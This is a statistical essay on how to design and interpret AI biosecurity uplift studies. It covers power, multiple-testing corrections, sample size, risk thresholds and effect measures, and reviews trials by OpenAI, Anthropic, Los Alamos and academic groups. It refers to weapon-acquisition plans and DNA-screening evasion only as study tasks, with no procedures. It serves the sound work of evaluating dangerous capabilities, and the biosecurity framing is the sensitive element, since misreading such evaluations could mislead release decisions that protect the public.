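His second argument treats the five tasks as coin flips. On every task, more experts scored 8 or higher in the GPT-4 arm than in the other arm. Five coins all land tails about 3% of the time (1 in 32), so he calls the result significant "even by that crude measure". But this calculation assumes that the five results are independent, and the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few of the stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would have tended to score higher on every task even if the model gave no help.

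This matters more when people's scores on different tasks are more strongly correlated. If the correlation between any two tasks is 0.5 and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the chance that a given arm leads on all five tasks by luck is one in six, compared with one in 32 if the tasks were uncorrelated. The same problem weakens an argument Marcus quotes from a friend, who expected a combined measure to be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons pointed the same way. Those ten comparisons came from only two independent groups of people.

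Marcus also writes that experts were four times more likely to succeed at the formulation task with GPT-4, and finds it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the press mentioned this. Of the 25 experts with the model, 4 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. If one more control had succeeded, the ratio would have been two instead of four. Marcus singled out this task after seeing results for five tasks and two groups, and a split like this is not surprising among ten comparisons. The result is a reason to run a larger study, as he recommends, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 quadruples an expert's chances of success.

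He is right on two smaller points. Groups of 25 are too small for a non-significant result to be reassuring, and a threshold of 8 out of 10 loses information because it treats a rise from 3 to 7 as no change. He is wrong, however, that OpenAI didn't name its statistical test. OpenAI named it in the appendix.

For a follow-up, Marcus proposed using a larger group of experts and preregistering a single test, which means registering it publicly before collecting data. The researchers would not correct the result for multiple comparisons. This is a good proposal even if one rejects his coin-flip argument.

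### Alternatives to correcting for every test

**One total score.** Averaging a person's scores across several tasks removes much of the luck in each score. Suppose a model raises scores on all five tasks by half a standard deviation, each arm has 25 people, and the correlation between tasks is again 0.5. A single test of the average at the 0.05 level would detect the uplift about 73% of the time. Five separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time, or less than 30% if the researchers corrected for 50 tests instead of five.

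Testing only the average across tasks can also miss a dangerous gain on one of them. If the model raised scores by a full standard deviation on one task and did nothing for the other four, the test of the average would detect this only about 23% of the time. A test of that one task, corrected for multiple testing, would detect it almost 90% of the time. This matters if a single step stops most would-be attackers. The FDA has a similar concern about combined outcomes in drug trials, where most of the benefit may come from the least important part, so it tells companies to examine and report each part along with the combined result.

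The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had one preregistered primary outcome, completion of three core tasks. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without correcting for multiple testing, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. This reason is weak because four unrelated tests still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The choice is easier to defend if readers treat the four results as leads to follow up, which is how the FDA treats exploratory outcomes.

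**Holm's method.** *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on the Bonferroni correction with almost no downside. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with alpha divided by the number of tests, the next with alpha divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Under Bonferroni, the threshold is 0.01 for every test, so only the first result is significant. Under Holm's method, the second is also significant because 0.012 is below 0.0125, but testing stops at the third because 0.020 is above 0.0167.

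Holm proved that his method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below alpha, however the tests are correlated, and argued that it should replace Bonferroni wherever Bonferroni is used. In his example of ten tests, the chance of detecting both of two moderate effects rose from 44% with Bonferroni to 57% with his method. But both methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value. No result in OpenAI's study passed Bonferroni, so none would have passed Holm's method with the same set of tests.

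The results of either method depend on how the tests are grouped. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, applies Holm's method within stated families of tests. With alpha at 0.05, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.006 to be significant in a family of eight comparisons, and below about 0.00014 in another family of 364. Researchers who choose the families after seeing the results can change which findings are significant, so the plan should specify the families.

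**Testing in a fixed order.** Researchers can rank the outcomes in advance and test each one at the full 0.05 level, as long as they stop at the first non-significant result. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, but the order matters a great deal. In an FDA example, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001, so the second result can't be called significant, although it would have passed a Bonferroni correction. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026) covers how a treatment's effect differs between groups of people. In its simulations, fixed-order testing had the most power of the methods compared at the first test and far less at later ones.

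OpenAI could have tested the experts' total accuracy first, the students' total accuracy second and the experts' completeness third. If the footnote refers to the experts, the first test would have been significant. The second would probably have failed to reach significance, in which case OpenAI would not have tested the experts' gain of 0.82 in completeness.

A joint model estimates the effect of AI access from all the tasks at once, while allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. It also accounts for the relationship between one person's five answers, which the coin-flip argument wrongly treats as independent. The researchers in the laboratory trial fitted a joint model to their five tasks, but only after seeing the results. A joint model requires more assumptions than a simple total, and if it estimates only one overall effect, it can hide a gain confined to a single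 task.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, lead with one overall estimate from eight sets of biology problems: novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. To analyse how people worked, such as how far they deferred to the AI, they used statistical models with a term for each participant. They corrected for these many comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of getting any false positives. If 25 of 50 tests had p-values of 0.02, this method would count all 25 as significant, while Bonferroni and Holm would count none. It is therefore useful for screening, when evaluators want a list of possible dangers and can check each one later.

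**Raw and corrected p-values together.** Vaccaro and colleagues argue that corrections in uplift studies should be lenient, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a study of building-management software with 85 users, is an example. One comparison had a raw p-value of 0.048 and a corrected one of 0.065. The effect size was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.46. The result is significant at the 0.05 level only before correction, but the evidence is nearly the same either way.

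OpenAI could have done this for total accuracy in one line of its main results. A company could then quote whichever p-value suits it, so evaluators who report both should state in advance which one will count towards the release decision.

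## Choosing sample size and error rates when a missed danger costs most

The number of people an uplift study needs depends on the smallest effect of concern, so evaluators have to set that first.

### Setting the smallest effect of concern

One way to set the smallest effect of concern is to work back from the harm. Suppose a developer expects 20 people a year to make a serious attempt at a dangerous task, and would restrict its model to prevent one extra success a year. Each percentage point of uplift adds 0.2 successes a year, so the smallest effect of concern is 5 points. If only five people a year would try, it is 20 points. From a baseline success rate of 5%, these are rises to 10% and 25%. The inputs are guesses, and success in a study is not the same as success in an attack, but a planner who skips this calculation still relies on guesses and leaves them unstated.

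Anthropic published a rare example in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It wrote that a fivefold uplift would create "significant additional risk", while 2.8-fold or less would keep risk acceptable. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Controls scored 25% on average, and people using Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Although this was below 2.8, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter protections.

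The caution was justified. Anthropic reports plus or minus 13 points on both averages. If this figure is the standard deviation between participants, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

The trial could not have reached the fivefold danger threshold however much the model helped. Controls scored 25% and no one can score above 100%, so the highest possible ratio was 4. Evaluators should check that the smallest effect that would concern them is possible at the baseline they expect. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind these thresholds.

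### From an effect to a number of people

Call the baseline rate p₁, the success rate with the model p₂, and the number of people in each arm n. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

With a one-sided alpha of 0.05, a result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time. For 95% power, the true difference has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher (for 80% power, another 0.84). Calling these two multipliers z_α and z_β and solving for n gives

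n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% requires 10.82 × 0.235 / 0.20², or about 64 people per arm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 10.82 × 0.1375 / 0.05², or about 595 per arm.

| Success rate with the model (baseline 5%) | Risk ratio | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 340 | 595 |
| 15% | 3 | 108 | 189 |
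| 25% | 5 | 36 | 64 |

The baseline in such a calculation is a forecast, and it can be badly wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* assumed that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of people with AI models would finish the trial's core tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power required about 75 people per arm, but far fewer people succeeded than assumed.

The formula is also approximate because it assumes that the observed difference follows a bell curve, which works poorly when successes are rare. Suppose each arm has 64 people, and three succeed with the model and none without it. The usual two-proportion z-test, which makes the same assumption, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Fisher's exact test gives 0.12, which is the probability that all three successful people would be in the model arm if the model made no difference. Relying on the z-test could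 therefore lead evaluators to report uplift on very weak evidence.

For this reason, the researchers in the 153-person trial, who had preregistered a z-test, switched to Fisher's test before they learned who was in which arm. Planners who use Fisher's test should also calculate power for it, by adding up the probabilities of every pair of counts that would be significant. With 64 people per arm and true rates of 5% and 25%, Fisher's test has about 93% power, and reaching 95% takes roughly 70 people per arm.

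### The proposal of Vaccaro and colleagues

Researchers in many fields plan for 80% power with alpha at 0.05, which makes a miss four times as likely as a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold gain. They keep alpha at 0.05 and recommend lenient corrections for multiple outcomes and an equivalence test after any non-significant result. Journals already require 95% power for many Registered Reports, which are studies they accept before the results exist.

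This is a large improvement on current practice, but it does less than Vaccaro and colleagues intend. They give priority to avoiding misses, yet 95% power and an alpha of 0.05 only set the two error rates equal. With Fisher's test, a miss is still more likely than a false alarm. In the design with 64 people per arm, the chance of missing a fivefold gain is about 7%, while the chance of a false alarm is below 2%.

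The fivefold example is also too high for many decisions. With 64 people per arm and a 5% baseline, Fisher's test would detect a tripling of the success rate about 51% of the time and a doubling about 19% of the time. The largest ratio among the earlier studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' table was about 2.5, and that result was enough for Anthropic to add protections. A study planned around a fivefold gain would often have missed the effects that developers have had to make decisions about.

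An uplift target stated only as a ratio ignores the baseline. A fivefold increase from a 1% success rate adds four successes per hundred attempts, while a doubling from 20% adds 20. Evaluators should set the target in percentage points, or at least convert the ratio into percentage points at the baseline they expect.

There are two arguments for planning a study around a fivefold gain. Such a study can still give a significant result for a smaller gain: if 3 of 64 controls succeed, 10 successes with the model are enough, a ratio of 3.3. Planning for a doubling would also take about nine times as many people. But a doubling could still be harmful, which is a reason to be open about what a small study can miss.

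### When an uncertain danger is enough to act on

A developer often has to decide while it is still unsure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a needless restriction costs 1 unit, a missed danger costs R units, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting the model costs 1 − p on average, because the cost is wasted only if the model is harmless. Releasing it without restrictions costs p × R on average. Restricting is cheaper when

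p × R > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + R).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If it is 100 times as bad, a probability of 1% is enough.

This is a demanding standard for anyone who wants to release a model based on a non-significant result. In the earlier example, a non-significant result from a study with 90% power lowered someone's probability of danger from 50% to about 10%, which is still twice the limit for R = 20. With 95% power, the probability would fall to 5.0%, still just above the limit of 4.8%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 0.6% after the study with 95% power and could release the model.

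R should count only the harm that the restriction would prevent. If safeguards would stop half of the attackers, an R of 20 becomes 10, and the limit rises to about 9%. No one knows R precisely, but under this rule people who disagree about a release have to say whether they disagree about the evidence or about R.

### What unequal costs imply for alpha

The same reasoning can be used to choose alpha. Suppose there are only two possibilities: the model has no effect, or it raises the success rate from 5% to 25%. For a study of a given size, the average cost of errors is

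p × R × (chance of a miss) + (1 − p) × alpha,

where p is now the probability of danger before the study. A lower alpha means fewer false alarms but more misses. The table gives the alpha with the lowest average cost when R is 20, using the bell-curve approximation.

| People per arm | Best alpha if danger was 50% likely beforehand | Best alpha if danger was 10% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
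| 64 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

An alpha as high as 0.76 means the developer should restrict the model unless people did worse with it than without it by about 8 points or more, because a study with 20 people per arm is too weak to clear a model that was as likely as not to be dangerous. With 150 people per arm, the best alpha is below the conventional 0.05, even though a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because a study that large hardly ever misses a fivefold gain. Adding participants reduces both kinds of error, whereas loosening the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

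Vaccaro and colleagues' equal error rates minimise the average loss when p is exactly 1/(1 + R). For R = 20, they suit an evaluator who thought beforehand that danger was about 5% likely. An evaluator who thought it more likely should accept more false alarms or, preferably, recruit more participants.

### The case against loose thresholds

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends a stricter alpha of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. It does so because early studies set precedents for a young field, and because researchers' many choices in analysing their data make false positives easy to produce. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and for very large preregistered studies.

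With a stricter alpha, a study needs more participants or loses power. For a one-sided test with 95% power, detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 25% takes 64 people per arm at an alpha of 0.05 and about 105 at 0.005. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 595 people per arm at 0.05 and about 980 at 0.005. If the study stays at 64 per arm under the stricter alpha, its chance of missing the rise to 25% increases from about 5% to 23%, by the same normal approximation.

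False alarms also do harm, and they do more when real dangers are rare. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which five are dangerous, with 64 people per arm and an alpha of 0.23. They will catch nearly all of the five but also raise about 22 false alarms, so roughly four in five of their warnings will be wrong. With an alpha of 0.05, they would raise about five false alarms. Each false alarm leads to unnecessary filters and access checks on a useful model. People who have seen most warnings turn out to be wrong may also ignore the next one, which would defeat the purpose of a loose threshold.

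Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators separate scientific claims from precautions. A published claim that a model helps novices make weapons should meet a high standard, but a developer deciding whether to add a filter needs only a probability of danger above 1/(1 + R). A study can therefore report "suggestive" evidence, a label the guidelines recommend, and still justify adding safeguards.

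Developers sometimes add protections before they judge that a model has crossed the relevant danger threshold. According to the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models had crossed its threshold for helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protective measures against both kinds of weapon. The post proposes formal warning levels between the thresholds, so that such decisions follow a rule.

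### Describing uplift instead of testing for it

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense in uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use a model and where they go wrong.

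Their view comes from a pilot with ten employees of the laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Over three days, each tried to insert a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce the protein, and prepare a sample for testing. Anyone who failed could try once more. An expert helped participants who got stuck, for example with wording a prompt.

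| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.26 for the first attempts. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, a study this size would have had only about 14% power. The experts' help also makes the results harder to interpret, because it may have helped some controls overcome the obstacles the study was meant to measure.

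The observations were more useful than the counts because they led to an idea for a safeguard that a p-value could not have provided. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that refusing to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment might hinder malicious novices.

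Their case against testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to randomise and to recruit more participants, and by the formula above, about 27 people per arm would give 95% power to detect a rise from 20% to 60%. They also say regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer, but a developer choosing which safeguards to release a model with does face one.

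Some of their own advice affects statistical power. They recommend tasks that almost no control participant can complete. According to the formula, detecting a 20-point gain with 95% power takes about 108 people per arm if the baseline is 20%, but only 64 if it is 5%. If the task is so hard that people fail even with the model, though, there is no gain to detect. They also suggest letting every participant attempt each stage of a task, even after failing the one before, which yields more data per person.

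Their rule of thumb for sample size is less convincing. They suggest dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure, so if that probability is 1%, the group with the model needs at least 100 people. They reason that evaluators want to catch uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people.

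The blog post *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) praises the pilot's focus on how uplift happens but concludes that the field needs larger laboratory studies. Researchers can do both in one study by closely observing how people work and recruiting enough participants to test whether the model helps.

### Why studies stay small

Time in a laboratory with specialised equipment is expensive, and the 153-person trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of it, with 39 four-hour sessions for each participant. A trial of the same length with 595 people per arm would need about 186,000 hours. Recruitment is also difficult because the people who matter most, such as real attackers, will not volunteer, and skilled professionals cost a lot. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had more than 1,000 participants. A study that takes a year may also end after the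 model it tested has been replaced.

When results are secret, researchers can't make up for small samples by pooling them. Three of those 16 studies will probably never appear in public, for commercial or security reasons. Anthropic shares some of its thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only with outside testing partners, so others can't check whether those evaluations were sensitive enough. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry, where independent experts could review a study's plan before it starts.

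Hazardous information also limits sample size, because participants in a study of a model without safeguards may learn something dangerous, and each extra participant adds to that risk. Harmless stand-in tasks such as the proinsulin experiment reduce the problem, but evaluators then have to argue that success at the stand-in predicts success at the real task.

One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommends using staggered product launches as natural experiments, since some people get a model earlier than others anyway. This could cheaply provide large samples for studying ordinary work such as programming. It is of little use for studying weapons development, because no one can record how many people tried to make a weapon and failed.

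Evaluators who can't afford a larger study can still report what theirs can detect, as the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for. The median study size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 people. With two equal arms and a 5% baseline, a study of that size has 95% power only for a rise to about 27%, more than a fivefold increase.

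## Reporting how large the effect is and how uncertain

Raising novices' success rate from 1% to 4% gives a risk ratio of 4, and so does raising it from 20% to 80%, but the first adds 3 successes per 100 novices and the second adds 60. Each common measure of effect size leaves out something a reader may need.

### Five ways to measure one effect

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it.

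| Success rate without and with the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 4% | 3 points | 4 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| 20% and 80% | 60 points | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 96% | 16 points | 1.2 | 6 | 0.20 |

The risk difference doesn't show the baseline success rate. A rise from 1% to 4% is only three percentage points, but it quadruples the number of successes, which matters if thousands of people try or if a single success would be a catastrophe. When the baseline is high, the risk ratio can make a large gain look small. With a baseline of 80%, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, so a model that prevents four-fifths of all failures, raising the success rate to 96%, has a ratio of only 1.2.

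The odds ratio has no such ceiling. It also describes the same effect whether researchers count successes or failures, since counting failures turns 6 into 1/6. It is the usual output of standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes. But people misread it as a risk ratio. The two are close when successes are rare in both arms, but for a rise from 20% to 80%, the risk ratio is 4 and the odds ratio is 16.

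When graders give scores, researchers often report the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. This measure depends on how much participants' scores vary. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, the 38-point gain with Claude Opus 4 is 2.9 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 13 points. In a more mixed group with a standard deviation of 26 points, the same gain would be 1.5 standard deviations. The measure also compares only averages, although the danger may come from a few unusually good plans.

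Time saved is easy to understand but leaves out everyone who never finishes. Suppose 2 of 10 people finish a task without the model, in four hours each. With it, those two finish in two hours each, and four others, who would have failed, finish in seven hours each. The average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 5.3, so the model appears to slow people down although it helped all six. Researchers can avoid this by reporting what share of each arm has finished after two hours, four hours and so on.

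For yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest remedy is to publish the counts. A reader can calculate every measure in the table from "6 of 20 with the model, 2 of 20 without."

### The ratio of assisted to unassisted performance

Anthropic has summarised uplift trials by dividing average performance with the model by average performance without it. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer this ratio. They argue that people without statistical training can understand "five times better", and that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring systems because the ratio has no units.

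Ratios can be compared across scales only if zero on each scale means that the person achieved nothing. OpenAI's graders scored answers from 1 to 10, so a rise from 2 to 3 gives a ratio of 1.5. Had they scored the same answers from 0 to 9, the rise would have been from 1 to 2 and the ratio 2. Studies also use different methods, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratory work. It adds that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high baseline, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms.

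Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is low. With 50 people per arm and a true baseline rate of 2%, the control arm has no successes in 36% of studies and exactly one in 37%. If four people in the model arm succeed, the ratio is infinite in the first case and 4 in the second, though the two cases differ by only one person's result.

The same instability affects the "novel-capability flag", Vaccaro and colleagues' name for an infinite ratio, which is meant to identify cases where a novice could not possibly have done the task alone. If the model has no effect and the true success rate is 2% in both arms, 23% of studies of this size will still raise the flag, because at least one person succeeds with the model and none of the controls do. With 200 people per arm, that falls to just under 2%. It is reasonable to look more closely at a flagged result, but the flag is a poor measure of how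 much the model helps.

### Intervals for a handful of successes

Many reports give uncertainty as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a success rate, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of people. If 1 of 20 people succeeds, this gives 5% plus or minus 9.6 points, so the interval starts below zero. If nobody succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that success is impossible.

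These cases are common. With 20 people and a true success rate of 5%, 36% of studies will have no successes, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every rate for which the observed result is within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, its limits are

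(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n).

For 1 success in 20, the interval runs from 0.9% to 24%, and for 0 in 20 it runs from 0% to 16%. With 20 people and a true rate of 5%, the interval contains the true rate about 92% of the time, which is slightly less than the intended 95% but far better than 64%.

An uplift study needs an interval for the difference between two rates. Newcombe's method builds one from the Wilson interval of each arm. In the invented study, 6 of 20 people succeeded with the model (30%, with a Wilson interval of 14.5% to 51.9%) and 2 of 20 without it (10%, with an interval of 2.8% to 30.1%). The lower limit for the difference combines the distance from 30% down to 14.5% with the distance from 10% up to 30.1%:

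20 − √(15.5² + 20.1²) ≈ −5 points.

The upper limit uses the other two distances:

20 + √(21.9² + 7.2²) ≈ +43 points.

The Koopman interval for the risk ratio applies Wilson's idea to both arms at once. It includes a ratio if the data are close enough to the best-fitting pair of success rates with that ratio. In the invented study, the ratio is 3 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 12.

The Koopman method also works when no control succeeds. If 3 of 50 people succeed with the model and none without it, the ratio is infinite, but the interval runs from 0.8 to infinity. These results are compatible with both a new capability and no effect. A report that gave the lower limit along with Vaccaro and colleagues' flag would make this clear.

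Many researchers use bootstrap intervals because they seem to need no assumptions. A computer draws thousands of new samples from the observed data, repeating some people and leaving out others, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. But if nobody succeeded, every new sample also has no successes, so the interval is 0% to 0%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a wide range of methods for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 observations. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. When researchers scored the same items as right or wrong under two conditions, no bootstrap method reached its nominal coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap was reliable for continuous scores and ratings, though its intervals tended to be too wide. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate.

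Those simulations mostly cover tests in which models answer the same questions. Uplift studies usually compare two separate groups of people, and Arawjo has not yet validated the accompanying software's intervals for that design, so they are no substitute for Newcombe's or Koopman's method in such studies. The warning about bootstrapping applies to small tests of a model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, gives bootstrap intervals for a DNA-screening test with only ten target pathogens.

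### Overlapping intervals

The difference between two groups can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that it isn't. Suppose 35 of 100 people succeed with a model and 20 of 100 without it. The Wilson intervals are 26% to 45% and 13% to 29%, which overlap. But Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 3 to 27 points.

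Chance errors in two separate groups partly cancel out. If both estimates have a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their difference is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, rather than 10. When two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, so requiring a gap between them is a much stricter test than the usual 0.05 threshold and can miss real uplift.

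Bars that show one standard error cause the opposite mistake, making readers too confident that there is a difference. When two such bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so a small gap between them is weak evidence of a difference. Papers use both standard-error bars and 95% intervals, and a reader who misses the caption may confuse them. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals because standard errors lead to overconfident conclusions. The safest choice is to plot the difference itself with a confidence interval.

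People misread single intervals too. Some treat an interval that includes zero as proof of no effect, a mistake people also make with p-values and one that intervals were meant to prevent. Others read the interval around an average as the range of individual results. Even if the average uplift is between 5 and 15 points, some people may gain 60 points and others nothing.

### Ten people and 206 questions

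Zhang and colleagues studied two groups of novices working on biology problems that need only a computer. Ten people from backgrounds such as English, psychology and film answered written questions over two months, alternating between questions with AI models and questions with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task, either with AI models or with only the internet. Those with AI access could use several leading 2025 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

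The written questions came from six benchmarks, or standard test sets. Four covered virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and advanced biological research, one (LAB-Bench) tested practical biology, and one (Humanity's Last Exam) was a general test. Two more benchmarks had long tasks in virology and in programming for biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

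The headline figure of 4.16 times the accuracy appears to be an odds ratio. The results section labels its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval and reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. From a baseline of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, or 3.6 times the baseline. The limits of the interval convert to accuracy ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3. The effect is still large, and the error from reading the odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies is small only because the baseline was low. With a baseline of 40%, the same odds ratio would mean 1.8 times the accuracy.

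The choice of measure also affects which result looks most alarming:

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

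Zhang and colleagues write that the gap was "even larger" for pathogens than for virology. The difference was larger for pathogens, but the ratio was larger for virology. In the three tasks with clear gains, the ratios vary much less than the differences, which gives some support to Vaccaro and colleagues' preference. The long virology task doesn't follow the pattern. Participants in both conditions received the key scientific paper, which may explain the high baseline of 58%. With that baseline, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.7. On another programming task, about evading DNA screening, nobody scored any points in either condition, so the ratio is undefined.

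The largest gain is in DNA design, but it comes from few participants. The benchmark lists 15 participants for each task, and the averages of 77.8% and 16.7% match 7 successes among 9 people and 1 among 6. If those were the counts, Newcombe's confidence interval for the 61-point gain runs from about 10 to 82 points.

The ten novices answered 206 written questions between them. The paper lists two participants for most questions, so there were roughly 400 answers, or about 40 per person. Treating these as answers from 400 different people would make the interval too narrow.

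Alternating between conditions helps, because a skilled person scores higher in both and the skill mostly cancels out. But some people gain more from a chatbot than others, and that variation doesn't cancel out. If individual gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average gain of ten people would have a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points. A 95% interval for the average gain among people like them would then extend about 11 points to each side, even if every participant answered a thousand questions. Adding questions would measure the gains of these ten people more precisely, but narrowing the interval for novices in general beyond that would require more participants.

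Zhang and colleagues' statistical models of how participants worked could let the effect of AI access vary from person to person. The researchers say only that the overall accuracy figure comes "after adjusting for variability", so it is unclear how far the interval accounts for these differences. Participants may also have learned some biology while using AI models and applied it to later questions they answered without AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

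Part of the novices' 10-point lead over experts may come from having more time. Novices with AI models scored 41% on the pathogen questions, and experts, who couldn't use AI, scored 31%. But the novices could take up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

### Human results in developers' reports

Zhang and colleagues worked independently of the companies whose models they tested. Developers' own results are harder to compare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small human trial of Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The table lists this trial alongside Anthropic's 2025 trial and two other reports from 2026.

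| Developer and model | People compared | Result | Uncertainty | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Ratio of 2.53 | ±13 points on each average | Ratios of 2.8 and 5 |
| Amazon, unnamed model (July 2026), in Gupta and colleagues | In each domain, 35 to 49 with the model and 85 to 92 without | Differences in expert scores | Significance after a Bonferroni correction | 10% of the scale |
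| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | No group without the model | Expert ratings from 0 to 4 | Chart of each rating | "Significantly help", without a figure |
| Reflection AI, Beam (November 2026) | 10 with Beam, 10 with another model | Difference of 6.2 points | Called not significant | "Material" uplift, without a figure |

Anthropic has moved away from reporting a ratio, though its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview still included two human uplift trials. The virology trial had only twelve biologists in one arm and six in the other. If scores varied equally in both arms, a 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about 1.1 standard deviations to each side, so only a very large effect would be distinguishable from zero.

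The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives no ratio, interval or p-value for human uplift. Experts in biology and chemistry developed attack scenarios with the model and then rated how much it had helped, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insights of a world-leading expert). The median rating from biologists was 2. Of three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a 0. Anthropic plots every rating, which at least shows this disagreement that an average would hide.

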